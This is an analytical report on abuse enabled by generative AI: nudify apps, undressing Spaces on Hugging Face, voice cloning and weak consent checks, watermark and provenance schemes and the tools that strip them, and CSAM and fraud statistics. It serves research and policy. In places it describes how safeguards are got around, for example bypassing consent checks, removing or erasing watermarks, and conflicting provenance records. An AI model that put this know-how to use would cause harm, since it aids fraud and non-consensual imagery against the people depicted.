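The 935 likeness models in the study by Wang and colleagues are not comparable with the earlier count of 35,000. Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, between the two counts. Wang and colleagues also searched with ten terms for each category, which might miss an adapter whose title is just an actress's name. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make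 deepfake porn* found dozens of models there that were explicitly for making pornographic pictures of female celebrities. Hugging Face removed only some of the models that Transformer reported.

Wang and colleagues found 16 likeness models of online content creators where the maker openly stated in the description that the training data came from the creator's own social media. One maker listed the woman's OnlyFans, X, Instagram and Reddit accounts. She may have consented to subscribers seeing those pictures, but that is not consent to a tool that generates an unlimited number of new ones.

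Published adapters mainly threaten people with some public following, because modifiers have little reason to publish an adapter of someone few people know. Someone who wants to target a classmate could train an adapter privately, but does not need to, because an image-editing model or nudify app requires only an uploaded photograph. A hub that bans likeness adapters therefore protects actresses and influencers more than schoolgirls.

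### Nudify apps

Nudify apps hide the earlier steps of modifying and sharing a model from their users. Some sites have charged as little as six cents a picture or let users watch advertisements instead of paying, and the result can arrive in about 15 seconds. Ding and Suresh (2025) counted nearly 200 nudifying programs, which they group with open-source face-swapping models in one "malicious technical ecosystem". People without technical skill can use these tools to make non-consensual intimate imagery of adults within minutes.

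Prices can be this low because the operator pays for very little. For example, if a rented processor costs two dollars an hour and takes ten seconds to make a picture, the computing for each picture costs a little over half a cent. Someone else spent millions training the base model and published it for free, and a modifier may have supplied the adapter.

Operators' earnings are much harder to establish. Outsiders can estimate a website's visits but usually not the share of visitors who pay, so the accuracy of any estimate of the industry's revenue depends on how well it guesses that share. If a million people visit a site and each paying customer spends ten dollars, the site takes in $100,000 when 1% of visitors pay and $10,000 when 0.1% do.

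Some sites say they have sold AI-generated nudes since 2018, four years before Stable Diffusion, so open image generators did not create this business. According to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, the business changed in 2023, when general-purpose models let anyone with a single photo and an internet connection target any woman. Earlier face-swapped videos had mostly shown prominent women. In 2025, Indicator called the apps "as entrenched as ever", despite some progress against sites that distribute the results.

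This history complicates the case against open image models, because nudify apps could go back to older methods without them. The pictures would probably be worse, and operators would probably have more work. The better argument is that open models made the apps cheaper, more convincing and easier to start, so when one is closed, a competitor can now replace it using the same free parts.

An app has weaknesses that a private copy of a model lacks. It needs a web host, a way to take payments and a way to attract customers. Its operator can also see every photograph users upload and could refuse abusive requests, but the business depends on those requests.

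### Undressing tools on Hugging Face

People can also find nudify tools outside dedicated apps. Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million Spaces, web pages where visitors can try a model for free in their browser. It prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. In *Unmoderated by Design*, an AI Forensics report, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined how far the Spaces themselves enforce those rules.

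A language model read the source code of nearly 500 Spaces that produced images or video, drawn from the most-liked Spaces in 14 kinds of generation task, and looked for any check on inputs or outputs. About 3% checked their output, typically with the old Stable Diffusion safety checker, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. Reading code can miss a filter that runs elsewhere, such as at an outside company that generates the picture for the Space, so the true percentages may be slightly higher.

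Missing filters would matter little if the models could not produce nudity, so Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They prompted each one, in six plain words, to make a clothed woman topless, using an AI-generated picture to avoid harming anyone. Seven of the nine models produced the requested image. The test was of the models rather than the Spaces, although press reports often describe it as a test of nine Spaces. The researchers tried only one prompt, so the other two models might have produced the image with different wording.

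To measure what people ask for, the audit's researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, without advertising them as sexual, and recorded requests for a week. The Spaces generated nothing and returned an error message for every request. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified these, and the researchers checked some of the classifications by hand.

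- 73% of the requests, about 790, were sexual.
- 83% of the sexual requests, about 655, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. In 95% of these cases that person was a woman.
- 6.7% of the sexual requests, about 53, targeted a minor.
- Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable public figure.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because Spaces that advertise themselves as sexual would presumably attract more such requests. That is true of those Spaces, but the figure could be too high for ordinary ones. Because every request failed, someone determined to undress a particular woman may have tried several wordings, each counted separately, while someone who wanted a background removed probably went elsewhere. The researchers deliberately recorded nothing that would identify users, so they can't say how many people sent the 1,081 requests.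 Hosted services also refuse sexual edits but allow background removal, so free Spaces would get a disproportionate share of people turned away by other tools.

Even if the true share were a third of the reported one, about a quarter of the requests to an ordinary-looking photo editor would still be sexual. A more serious gap is that the researchers could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people rather than AI-generated ones. But few of the pictures showed celebrities, so their subjects look much more like the targets of nudify apps than like the people depicted by the adapters that Hawkins and colleagues counted.

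Hugging Face also hosts written advice. Bouchaud and Semenzin found user-made pages there that compared undressing services by price and by how well the result preserved the victim's face. Such pages can help people with no technical knowledge choose a service.

France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French police's online reporting service and the media regulator, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). In the United States, Senator Margaret Hassan sent Hugging Face a list of questions, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published. In her letter, she relays the company's reply to the press, in which it acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some makers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. The company also said that filtering prompts or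 scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

A Space can run almost any program, and Hugging Face can't attach one standard filter to 1.5 million programs that handle pictures in different ways. But it could require a safety check in any image-editing Space that it ranks highly or runs on its own computers, and it could test those Spaces by sending them a picture, as AI Forensics did.

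AI Forensics has since built a prototype that automates such testing. In *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul explain that checking the result for nudity is not enough, because people also make sexual pictures consensually. The test has to establish that the person in the uploaded photograph is still recognisable in the nude one. It cannot determine whether a user has permission, but it can identify tools that will undress whoever is in the picture, and the hub can act on them without inspecting private requests.

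## Voice cloning services and open speech models

AI Forensics can test a picture tool by checking whether its output shows a nude body. Testers have no such obvious sign to look for in a cloned voice, because the recording in a fraudulent call may contain only a young man telling his grandmother that he has had an accident and needs money. People also clone voices for ordinary work. Brookman (2025), who heads technology policy at Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, told a Senate committee that the tools speed up audio editing and narration and improve film dubbing.

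### From a few seconds of speech to a voice

Cloning usually starts with a speaker encoder, a network that turns a recording into a list of numbers called a speaker embedding. Developers train the encoder so that recordings of one person get similar lists, whatever that person is talking about. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

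a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that represents a voice. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. A speech model takes an embedding and a new text and generates sound that fits both, much as an image model generates a picture that fits a prompt.

The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model from Alibaba that can also clone a voice by using a recording and its transcript as an example to follow. This preserves the speaker's rhythm and intonation better than a speaker embedding does. Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from three seconds of speech without retraining, whereas early neural systems needed training for each new speaker, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026).

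Longer recordings improve the likeness somewhat. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a hosted Turkish service whose clones scored 0.56 for similarity to the real speaker when based on five seconds of speech, and 0.64 to 0.67 when based on 20 to 30 seconds. The service can also train a LoRA adapter on one to five minutes of speech, which raised the score from about 0.66 to 0.77 in a test with four speakers. By this measure, a short clip from social media provides much of the likeness that several minutes of speech would.

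### What a text filter can catch

Consumer Reports recommends that cloning services block phrases common in scams, according to Brookman. This would stop some frauds, since a request for gift card codes is almost always suspicious. But it could also block legitimate speech. A man who says he has crashed his car may be telling the truth, and a scriptwriter may need the same line for a radio play.

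The cloned part of a call can also be very short. One woman told Consumer Reports that she heard her daughter crying hysterically before an "officer" took over the call. If a cloning tool produced the crying, there would have been no objectionable text for a text filter to block. Such accounts don't prove that a clone was used, because a frightened parent can mistake a stranger's sobs for her child's.

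Some tools change a scammer's voice into someone else's as he talks, so he can answer questions. A filter would have no script to check in advance and would have to evaluate the conversation as it happened.

### How hosted services check consent

Because the words reveal so little, hosted services mostly try to check whose voice is being cloned and who is asking. The simplest check is a box the user ticks to confirm that they have the right to copy the voice. A stronger check requires the speaker to read a consent statement aloud. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* recommends recording the speaker live through a microphone as they read a new sentence that names the cloning model, so that nobody can reuse an old recording.

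*Alania-2* describes a voice verification check and reports its measured error rates. Before the service trains an adapter, it displays one of about three million sentences at random, and the speaker has 15 minutes to read it aloud. A speech recogniser checks the words. The service then compares the speaker embedding of the reading with that of the uploaded recordings and rejects the request if the similarity is below 0.45.

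In a test with 13 people, this threshold rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of pairs from different speakers. The acceptance rate is based on 2,460 pairs, but the rejection rate is based on only 84. One rejection in 84 would be 1.2%, so the 0.5% can't come from simply counting rejections, and the true rejection rate could be several times higher.

The impostors in the test were real people speaking in their own voices, so the error rates don't show how well the check detects a clone. Hugging Face concedes that its own design is not foolproof against synthetic speech from another system.

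A more basic gap is that Alania-2 requires the live reading only for adapters. Someone with one clip of a stranger would want the quick clone, which is based on three to 30 seconds of speech, and for that Alania-2 accepts the user's statement that the speaker agreed.

A service can also refuse to copy voices on a protected list. Biometric Update reports that one of the companies Consumer Reports examined blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. As with faces, a longer list makes false matches more likely. At Alania-2's error rate, about three in four ordinary customers would falsely match somebody on a list of 300 if the errors were independent. Such a list also won't include private individuals, such as a grandson whose voice is cloned to deceive his grandparents.

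Payment details and tracing discourage abuse by making it easier to find the customer afterwards. Consumer Reports wants companies to collect credit card information, watermark their audio and provide a tool that recognises their own output. Investigators have to connect the recording to a service and the account to a person, so tracing works poorly if a company only asks for an email address.

### Six products and one later test

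Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* summarises a comparison from March 2025. The researchers chose free or cheap products with a range of safeguards and tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. Brookman gives the results:

| Product | Consent check | Easily cloned the employee's voice | Customer details required |
|---|---|---|---|
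| ElevenLabs | Ticked box or similar statement | Yes | More than name and email |
| Speechify | Ticked box or similar statement | Yes | Name, email or both |
| PlayHT | Ticked box or similar statement | Yes | Name, email or both |
| Lovo | Ticked box or similar statement | Yes | Name, email or both |
| Descript | Spoken phrase | No | Name, email or both |
| Resemble AI | Spoken phrase | No | More than name and email |

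ElevenLabs asked for more information about its customers than Descript did but made less effort to confirm the speaker's consent. But according to IT Brew (2025), Consumer Reports noted that users could easily get past Descript's consent check. The researchers picked the six products for their variety, so four failures out of six doesn't mean that two-thirds of the market had no real consent check.

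The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by law students at UCLA, describes a later test of Speechify. By July 2026, the service was asking users to read a script and then tick a box, but it did not check whether the recording matched the script. The testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure, and Speechify generated all the scam messages listed in the complaint.

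The complaint is meant to persuade regulators to act against one company, so it offers little evidence about whether the industry has improved. The students' argument that Speechify accounts can't be traced to a real person is also weaker than it looks. They list voice cloning as a feature of plans that cost at least $19 a month, and card payments can usually be traced, although they say users can get around some of the paywalls.

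### The Biden robocall of January 2024

Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received an automated call that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. A political consultant and a magician had made the voice with ElevenLabs, according to Brookman. On 25 January, Pindrop, a company that sells protection against voice fraud, announced that it had identified the speech engine. By May the consultant faced a $6 million fine and criminal charges, though a jury later acquitted him.

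This recording was unusually easy to trace. Many voters received the same message, so investigators could get a copy, whereas the victim of a private call often has no recording. The voice also came from a commercial service, so the company could look for the account that generated it. If the pair had used an open-weight model, specialists might still have recognised the model and phone companies would still have had records of the calls, but no company would have had a record of the request to generate the voice.

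Tracing did not stop the calls from reaching voters. Even after the publicity, not every service protected Biden's voice. According to the Consumer Federation of America complaint, Speechify produced the same message in a clone of his voice more than two years later.

### Open speech models in 2026

Open-weight speech models sound somewhat less natural than the best hosted ones. For Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, listeners hear two unidentified models read the same text and choose the more natural one. Around June 2026, Alibaba's hosted Fun-Realtime-TTS led with an Elo score of 1224. The best open-weight models were Fish Audio S2 Pro (1117), Step Audio EditX (1115) and Mistral's Voxtral TTS (1081).

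In the standard Elo formula, a lead of d points gives the stronger side a winning chance of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The 107-point gap means listeners would prefer the best hosted model to the best open-weight model about 65% of the time.

Impersonation depends more on how closely a model copies a particular person's voice, which that ranking doesn't measure. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen3-TTS reproduced speakers' voices more closely than commercial systems from MiniMax and ElevenLabs in all ten languages. An open model can therefore sound less natural in general and still clone voices very well.

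Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle either. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight voice cloning model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Their company, Zyphra, also released the training code.

Some developers have tried to limit cloning during or after a model's release. Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model for long conversations between several speakers, in August 2025. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had removed the text-to-speech code because people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". By then, someone had put a copy online. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* page on Hugging Face still offers the weights of a smaller version.

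For its next speech model, in December 2025, Microsoft supplied the voices as ready-made embeddings "to mitigate deepfake risks" and asked anyone who wanted another voice to contact its team. Mistral did something similar with Voxtral TTS in March 2026. According to vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide to running the model, the public weights lack the encoder that processes a reference recording. Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* lists 20 preset voices and directs people who want others to the company's own platform.

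A developer can share most of a speech model but keep the encoder on its own servers, so that it can still check consent and close accounts. Users cannot get around this by deleting a file, as they might with a safety checker, because cloning requires the encoder. A skilled team might build a replacement, however. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) reports that one extra layer and a fairly short round of fine-tuning enabled a video generator to clone voices, and that the result matched speakers more closely than five specialised cloning models.

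Few people would rebuild an encoder when Qwen3-TTS includes one. Mistral's decision limits what people can do with Voxtral but probably has little effect on how many people can clone a voice.

### How often listeners believe a clone

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 people and asked whether both came from the same speaker. The first recording was always a real one of a public figure. In some pairs, the second was a clone made with Cartesia Sonic 3, a commercial system. In others, it was a different speaker of the same gender, broad age group and accent group.

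| Second recording | Responses of "same speaker" |
|---|---|
| Another real recording of the same person | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 59% |
| A real recording of a different person | 26% |
| A clone of a different person | 27% |

Listeners judged 59% of the cloned pairs to be the same person, but they judged only 69% of the genuine pairs that way, which makes the 59% less reassuring. The rate for clones was about three-quarters of the way from the rate for strangers' voices to the rate for genuine pairs. The clones varied widely in quality, and for about a quarter of the cloned pairs, most listeners thought they heard two different people.

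The experiment doesn't show how often a fraudulent call would succeed. Listeners did not correctly identify the first speaker in 78% of trials, but a grandmother who gets a call from a clone of her grandson knows his real voice. Knowing it may help her notice a flaw, but she is also frightened and has no reason to expect a test. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an earlier study by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners accepted clones as the real person about 80% of the time. The two studies used different recordings, so this experiment's lower figure doesn't mean clones have become less convincing.

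People are bad at detecting AI speech even when asked to listen for it. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested listeners on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and they did worse than chance, partly because they often mistook human recordings for synthetic ones. Professional experience may not be enough either. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), two forensic voice examiners detected 94% of English sentences from a speech model released in 2022 but only 65% of those from a 2024 ElevenLabs system. Two examiners are too few to represent the profession, but families who listen for odd pauses are unlikely to do better.

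### What the fraud figures count

The FBI counted complaints involving AI separately for the first time in its 2025 internet crime report. PPC Land reports that there were 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the $20.9 billion that victims reported losing to all internet crime. These figures cover more than voice fraud, since scammers also used AI for fake profiles, identity documents and videos, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

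Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The remaining $261 million covers all other AI-related fraud, including the "family in distress" calls that AARP, an organisation for older Americans, mentions in its summary. Some investment scams may also have used cloned voices, so neither figure isolates losses from voice cloning. The FBI warned that its AI figures could be too low. Many victims never learn that a voice was synthetic, though others may mistake a human impersonator for AI.

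The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) gives a much larger total for impersonation, with more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025 and losses of $3.5 billion. But scammers reached these victims through texts, emails and social media as well as by phone, and the total includes scams that involved no AI. Neither agency's published totals separate crimes that used a hosted service from those that used an open model, so we can't tell from them which one needs tighter control.

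### Phones, banks and calling back

Cloning a voice takes less preparation than some of the image abuse described earlier, because the speech model needs no adapter trained on the victim. A model hub's ban on adapters of real people therefore doesn't prevent voice cloning. The words spoken also give a filter little to detect, so much of the protection has to come from phone companies, banks and the people who answer the calls.

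A phone company can look for a number that makes thousands of calls, but a single scam call looks like any other. A bank can question or delay an unusual transfer even if it knows nothing about the voice that persuaded the customer. Bank warnings don't always work, though. One woman told Consumer Reports that a teller warned her about a scam when she came to withdraw $5,000, but she didn't believe the teller because she was sure she had heard her grandson.

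Some banks identify customers by voice. Tang and Groh expect that ordinary voice authentication would probably accept many clones, including some that human listeners would reject. A bank can reduce that risk by requiring another check besides voice before it moves money.

Calling back is the simplest defence for families. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, advises people to place a call themselves, and the FTC similarly advises people who receive fake toll demands to use a phone number or website they know is real. If a scammer copies a grandson's voice, his grandmother can hang up and dial the number she has always used, and she will normally reach her grandson. She doesn't have to judge whether the first voice was real, and the method works whichever tool produced it.

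## Watermarks and origin labels, and the tools that strip them

When no filter prevents a picture, video or recording, the generator can still mark the file so that other people can find out where it came from. This origin label depends on help from the company whose software made the file, whereas a grandmother can check a call in her grandson's cloned voice by calling him back without the company's help.

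| Mark | What it contains | Who can read it | Compression and screenshots | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible mark | A logo or line of text | Anyone who looks | Survives both | Cropping or retouching can remove it |
| Signed metadata | A signed record of the file's origin and changes | Anyone with a checking tool | Compression breaks the record's link to the file; a screenshot leaves the record behind | Breaks the link unless the editing program signs a new record |
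| Invisible mark added after generation | A faint pattern, often with a short coded message | Whoever has the matching detector | The better ones usually survive | Depends on the mark and the edit |
| Mark trained into the model | A similar pattern that the model itself produces | Whoever has the matching detector | Usually survives mild changes | Depends on the mark and the edit |

### Signed metadata

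The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A program that follows it attaches a manifest, a list of statements such as which model created a picture. The program also calculates a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and signs the manifest with a secret key. A checking tool can then confirm whose key signed the manifest and that nobody has altered it since.

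Saving a picture at lower quality changes its bytes, so the hash no longer matches even if the picture looks the same. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) points out that metadata also often disappears by accident. C2PA therefore also allows looser links, such as an invisible watermark that leads back to the record.

A valid signature does not prove that the record is complete or true, and C2PA does not require signers to disclose that an image is AI-generated. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced 500 AI-generated images whose valid manifests mentioned only human editing, although each image also carried an invisible watermark identifying it as AI-generated. A public checking site presented one of these images as edited by a person because the site reads only the metadata.

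The simple remedy is to check both signals and compare them. A program that did this sorted all 3,500 test images correctly. However, the researchers had added the marks themselves and knew which detector to use, while a newsroom often would not know which one it needed.

### How an invisible mark works

Google's SynthID uses two neural networks. An encoder f makes small changes to a finished picture x, and a detector g decides whether those changes are present. Gowal and colleagues describe training the pair to minimise the average of

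ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here τ is a random everyday edit, such as compression, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The correct answer is +1 for a marked picture and −1 for an unmarked one. The detector is trained on edited pictures, so it learns to find marks after everyday edits. The limit ε keeps the visible difference d small. Raising ε makes the mark easier for the detector to find but also easier for people to see.

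Many marks also carry a message. Pixel Seal, a mark from Meta that Nemecek and colleagues used, hides 256 bits (ones and zeros). An unmarked picture matches about half of them by chance, so the researchers required a match of at least 192 bits, or three-quarters, to count a picture as marked. If each bit were a fair coin toss, an unmarked picture would reach that threshold less than once in a trillion tries. After moderate compression, a 10% crop or a simulated screenshot, all 500 marked pictures still matched at least 90% of the bits.

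### Detection before and after editing

Google compared SynthID-O, a version it offers to partners, with seven other invisible marks. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 kinds of ordinary edit to 10,000 photographs, with detectors set to flag about 0.1% of unmarked pictures by mistake. These are the results for five of the marks:

| Mark | Detected before editing | Detected after editing (average) | Detected after spatial edits, such as rotation |
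|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 100% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Watermark Anything | 100% | 90.6% | 84.3% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 99.98% | 89% | 68% |
| StegaStamp | 100% | 72% | 25% |
| InvisMark | 100% | 70% | 61% |

Google chose the edits used to test its own product, which may have favoured SynthID-O. An outside benchmark, *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), supports the general pattern, though it did not include SynthID. It tested 32 invisible marks, and none survived every edit. Many modern marks survived moderate compression, blur and small crops, but many otherwise robust ones failed when the picture was rotated by, say, 30 degrees.

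AI editing is a harder test because the editor redraws much of the picture. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (Lee and Cho, 2026) tested eight marks, most of them hidden in the generator's starting noise, against five AI editors. The detectors were set to flag about 1% of unmarked pictures, ten times the rate in Google's test. After one edit, they still found seven of the marks at least 98.6% of the time, but they found the eighth, Tree-Ring, in only 63% to 80% of pictures. After five successive edits, detection of Tree-Ring fell from 98% to 6%, while five of the other marks were still detected 100% of the time.

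*Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) presents a more pessimistic view, that ordinary AI editing can unintentionally erase robust marks. Differences in the kind of mark probably explain part of the disagreement. Abud and colleagues found that marks added during generation generally survived AI redrawing much better than marks added afterwards. People can still deliberately remove or forge many kinds of mark that survive ordinary editing.

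### Marks on open-weight models

A separate program usually adds the logo, signature or invisible pattern after the model has finished, so someone running a private copy can leave that program out. SDXL, for example, comes with an invisible marker, which Nemecek and colleagues switched off to keep it from interfering with their experiment. Marks hidden in the starting noise are optional too, since whoever runs the model supplies the noise. And if a developer published its secret signing key with the weights, anyone could sign anything in its name.

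Training the watermark into the model removes the separate marking step. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) first trained a marker that works on the compressed grid inside an image generator. They then fine-tuned either the generator's main network or its decoder to reproduce the marked results without the marker. Picture quality hardly changed, and the detector recovered an average of about 95% of the message's bits across a range of edits when the mark was in the main network and 97% when it was in the decoder.

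A watermark can be built into a model's main network or its decoder, but neither location is secure once users can change the model. Fine-tuning with LoRA can erase a watermark from the main network, so a hobbyist who trains an adapter on a drawing style might weaken the watermark without knowing it. A watermark in the decoder survives such training but disappears if someone replaces the decoder. Because LoRA adapters are by far the most common modification on model-sharing hubs, the decoder looks like the better place, unless a compatible decoder without a watermark is already available.

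A watermark trained into a model also carries the same message in every copy of the model, so it can identify the model but not the person who used it. A hosted service can embed a different message for each user.

Open speech models have the same weakness. Resemble AI distributes its open-weight model Chatterbox with a program that adds an inaudible mark to each recording after the model generates the speech, but a scammer who runs the model himself can leave that program out. When the mark is present, it could help an investigator who has the recording and the right detector. It doesn't help a person answering a scam call unless the phone company checks the sound during the call.

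### The Sora 2 watermark removers

Keeping a model's weights private does not protect a label once the file leaves the service. OpenAI never released Sora 2's weights, and it put a moving logo on the videos. Soon after Sora 2 launched, 404 Media found half a dozen websites that removed the logo. Its reporters tested three of them, and all three worked.

Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that the removal of Sora's watermark was predictable, since other generators' visible marks had also been removed. A removal tool needs only the finished video, so OpenAI could not prevent removal by tightening Sora's filters or closing an account.

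Viewers could still tell that a clip was AI-generated if nobody had removed the cloud logo, and most harmless clips may have kept it. But viewers who had learned to look for the logo might also have trusted a video without it more.

### Unmarked files and labelled fakes

If a reliable detector finds a generator's mark in a file, that is good evidence that the generator made or altered it. A missing mark does not show that a file is genuine. An unmarked file may come from a camera, from a generator that adds no marks, or from a generator whose mark was later removed. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking.

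Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the pictures on a website are AI-generated and 60% of those carry a readable mark. Out of 100 pictures, 30 are marked, 20 are generated but unmarked, and 50 are real. An unmarked picture has a 20 in 70 (about 29%) chance of being generated. The chance may be much higher for a suspicious unmarked picture of a politician, because someone who wants to deceive voters has a reason to choose a tool that leaves no mark.

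For sexual fakes, even a perfect label does not prevent most of the harm. Ding and Suresh note that many nudifying tools already stamp their output as fake, and that people often post the results with captions saying they are not real images of the woman shown. She can still suffer humiliation, damage to her reputation and further abuse, and may withdraw from the internet. Ding and Suresh also cite a study in which people considered pornographic deepfakes no less wrong when they were labelled as fictional.

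Labels are more useful against political deception and voice fraud, which work only if people believe the fake. A mark on a sexual image might help a moderator or the police trace the tool that made it, but the victim needs the image taken down whether or not viewers know it is fake.

### Marking duties in the EU and California

The transparency duties in the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 50(2) covers the marking and detection of generated content, and Article 50(4) covers the disclosure of deepfakes and some AI-generated text, according to the European Commission's *First draft of the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2025). Companies that provide generators must mark the content. Users of the generators must disclose deepfakes, but the Act exempts personal, non-professional use, so this duty does not apply to a teenager who makes a fake of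 a classmate.

The European Commission's final code, released in June, is voluntary. The Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), describes it as practical steps for meeting the Act's requirements.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day. It applies to image, video and audio generators that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in the content and let users add a visible one.

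They must also offer a free detection tool, but the amending bill, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), only requires each tool to recognise its own provider's content. Someone with a suspicious picture may therefore have to try several companies' tools, and negative results from all of them would still not prove the picture is real. Public tools also create a security risk, because a person trying to remove a mark can use them to check whether it has gone. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting how quickly people can query a detector.

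Later phases of the California law cover large platforms, camera and recorder makers, and websites that offer model weights for download, according to the National Law Review. In December 2026, the duties in force still apply to providers of large generators, and a nudify app with fewer than a million monthly users is too small to be covered.

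## Which tools people use to make abusive media

A filter on a hosted service can prevent only the abusive media that someone would otherwise have made with that service. If nine in ten fake nudes came from open-weight models on private computers, perfect filters on every hosted service would affect only the remaining tenth. Nobody has measured how much abusive media actually comes from each kind of tool. The FBI and FTC fraud totals don't break down cases by tool, and each source on sexual imagery covers a different part of the problem.

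### Offender forums and the IWF's counts

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source systems as "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate CSAM, partly because these systems run offline. The foundation (IWF) is a British charity with legal permission to view and assess CSAM so that it can get the material removed. Its analysts also read forums on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities.

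The International AI Safety Report describes modified open-weight image models as the most common tool for making AI-generated CSAM. Analysts found 202 adapted models on one forum in December 2025, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims. They have also seen offenders warn each other against hosted models such as Grok Imagine because they fear being identified, and some forums ban members who try to use them.

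These observations are good evidence about people who join such forums, who value anonymity and have others to teach them, but weaker evidence about people who type a request into a chatbot at home and tell nobody. The IWF also gives no percentage to support its statement about the tool of choice. A percentage would be hard to work out because people can strip the model's name from a file.

The IWF's most quoted figure is a 26,362% rise in AI videos of child sexual abuse. It comes from *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), which reports that analysts found 3,440 videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The IWF later raised the 2025 count to 3,443, which makes the rise 26,385%. The percentage means very little because the starting number is so small. If analysts had found 26 videos in 2024, the rise would have been about 13,000%.

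Other counts grew much more slowly. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) covers reports that contained realistic AI material, and IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives the combined growth in images and videos.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
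| Reports containing AI material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI images and videos together | About 7,040 (calculated) | 8,029 | +14% |
| AI images alone | About 7,030 (calculated) | 4,586 | About −35% |

The number of AI images the IWF found seems to have fallen by a third in the year that the number of videos rose sharply. People who had been making still pictures may have switched to video when the generators improved, or analysts may have come across different collections. But in the first half of 2026 the IWF found 6,310 AI images, 40% more than the 4,512 it now gives for all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026).

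IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that AI images made up about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the charity recorded in 2025. But these figures count what analysts found, and one person can produce many pictures of the same child in an evening. The IWF also can't see models and pictures that stay on offline devices or pass between people over encrypted networks.

### What companies report to NCMEC

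NCMEC's CyberTipline received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Most of the 2025 reports did not involve anyone using a generator, so the 300-fold increase in reports does not show that abuse increased by the same amount.

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI services | 1.1 million |
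| Other CSAM that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Use of AI on an abuse file, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | More than 133,000 |
| Attempts to generate CSAM by uploading a file and writing a prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | More than 3,000 |

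Amazon's 1.1 million reports concerned possible CSAM in AI training datasets, according to NCMEC. A scan of such a dataset can find abuse photographs made without AI. Amazon said it had obtained the material from outside sources and could not give details about its origin, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. NCMEC could not act on any of these reports.

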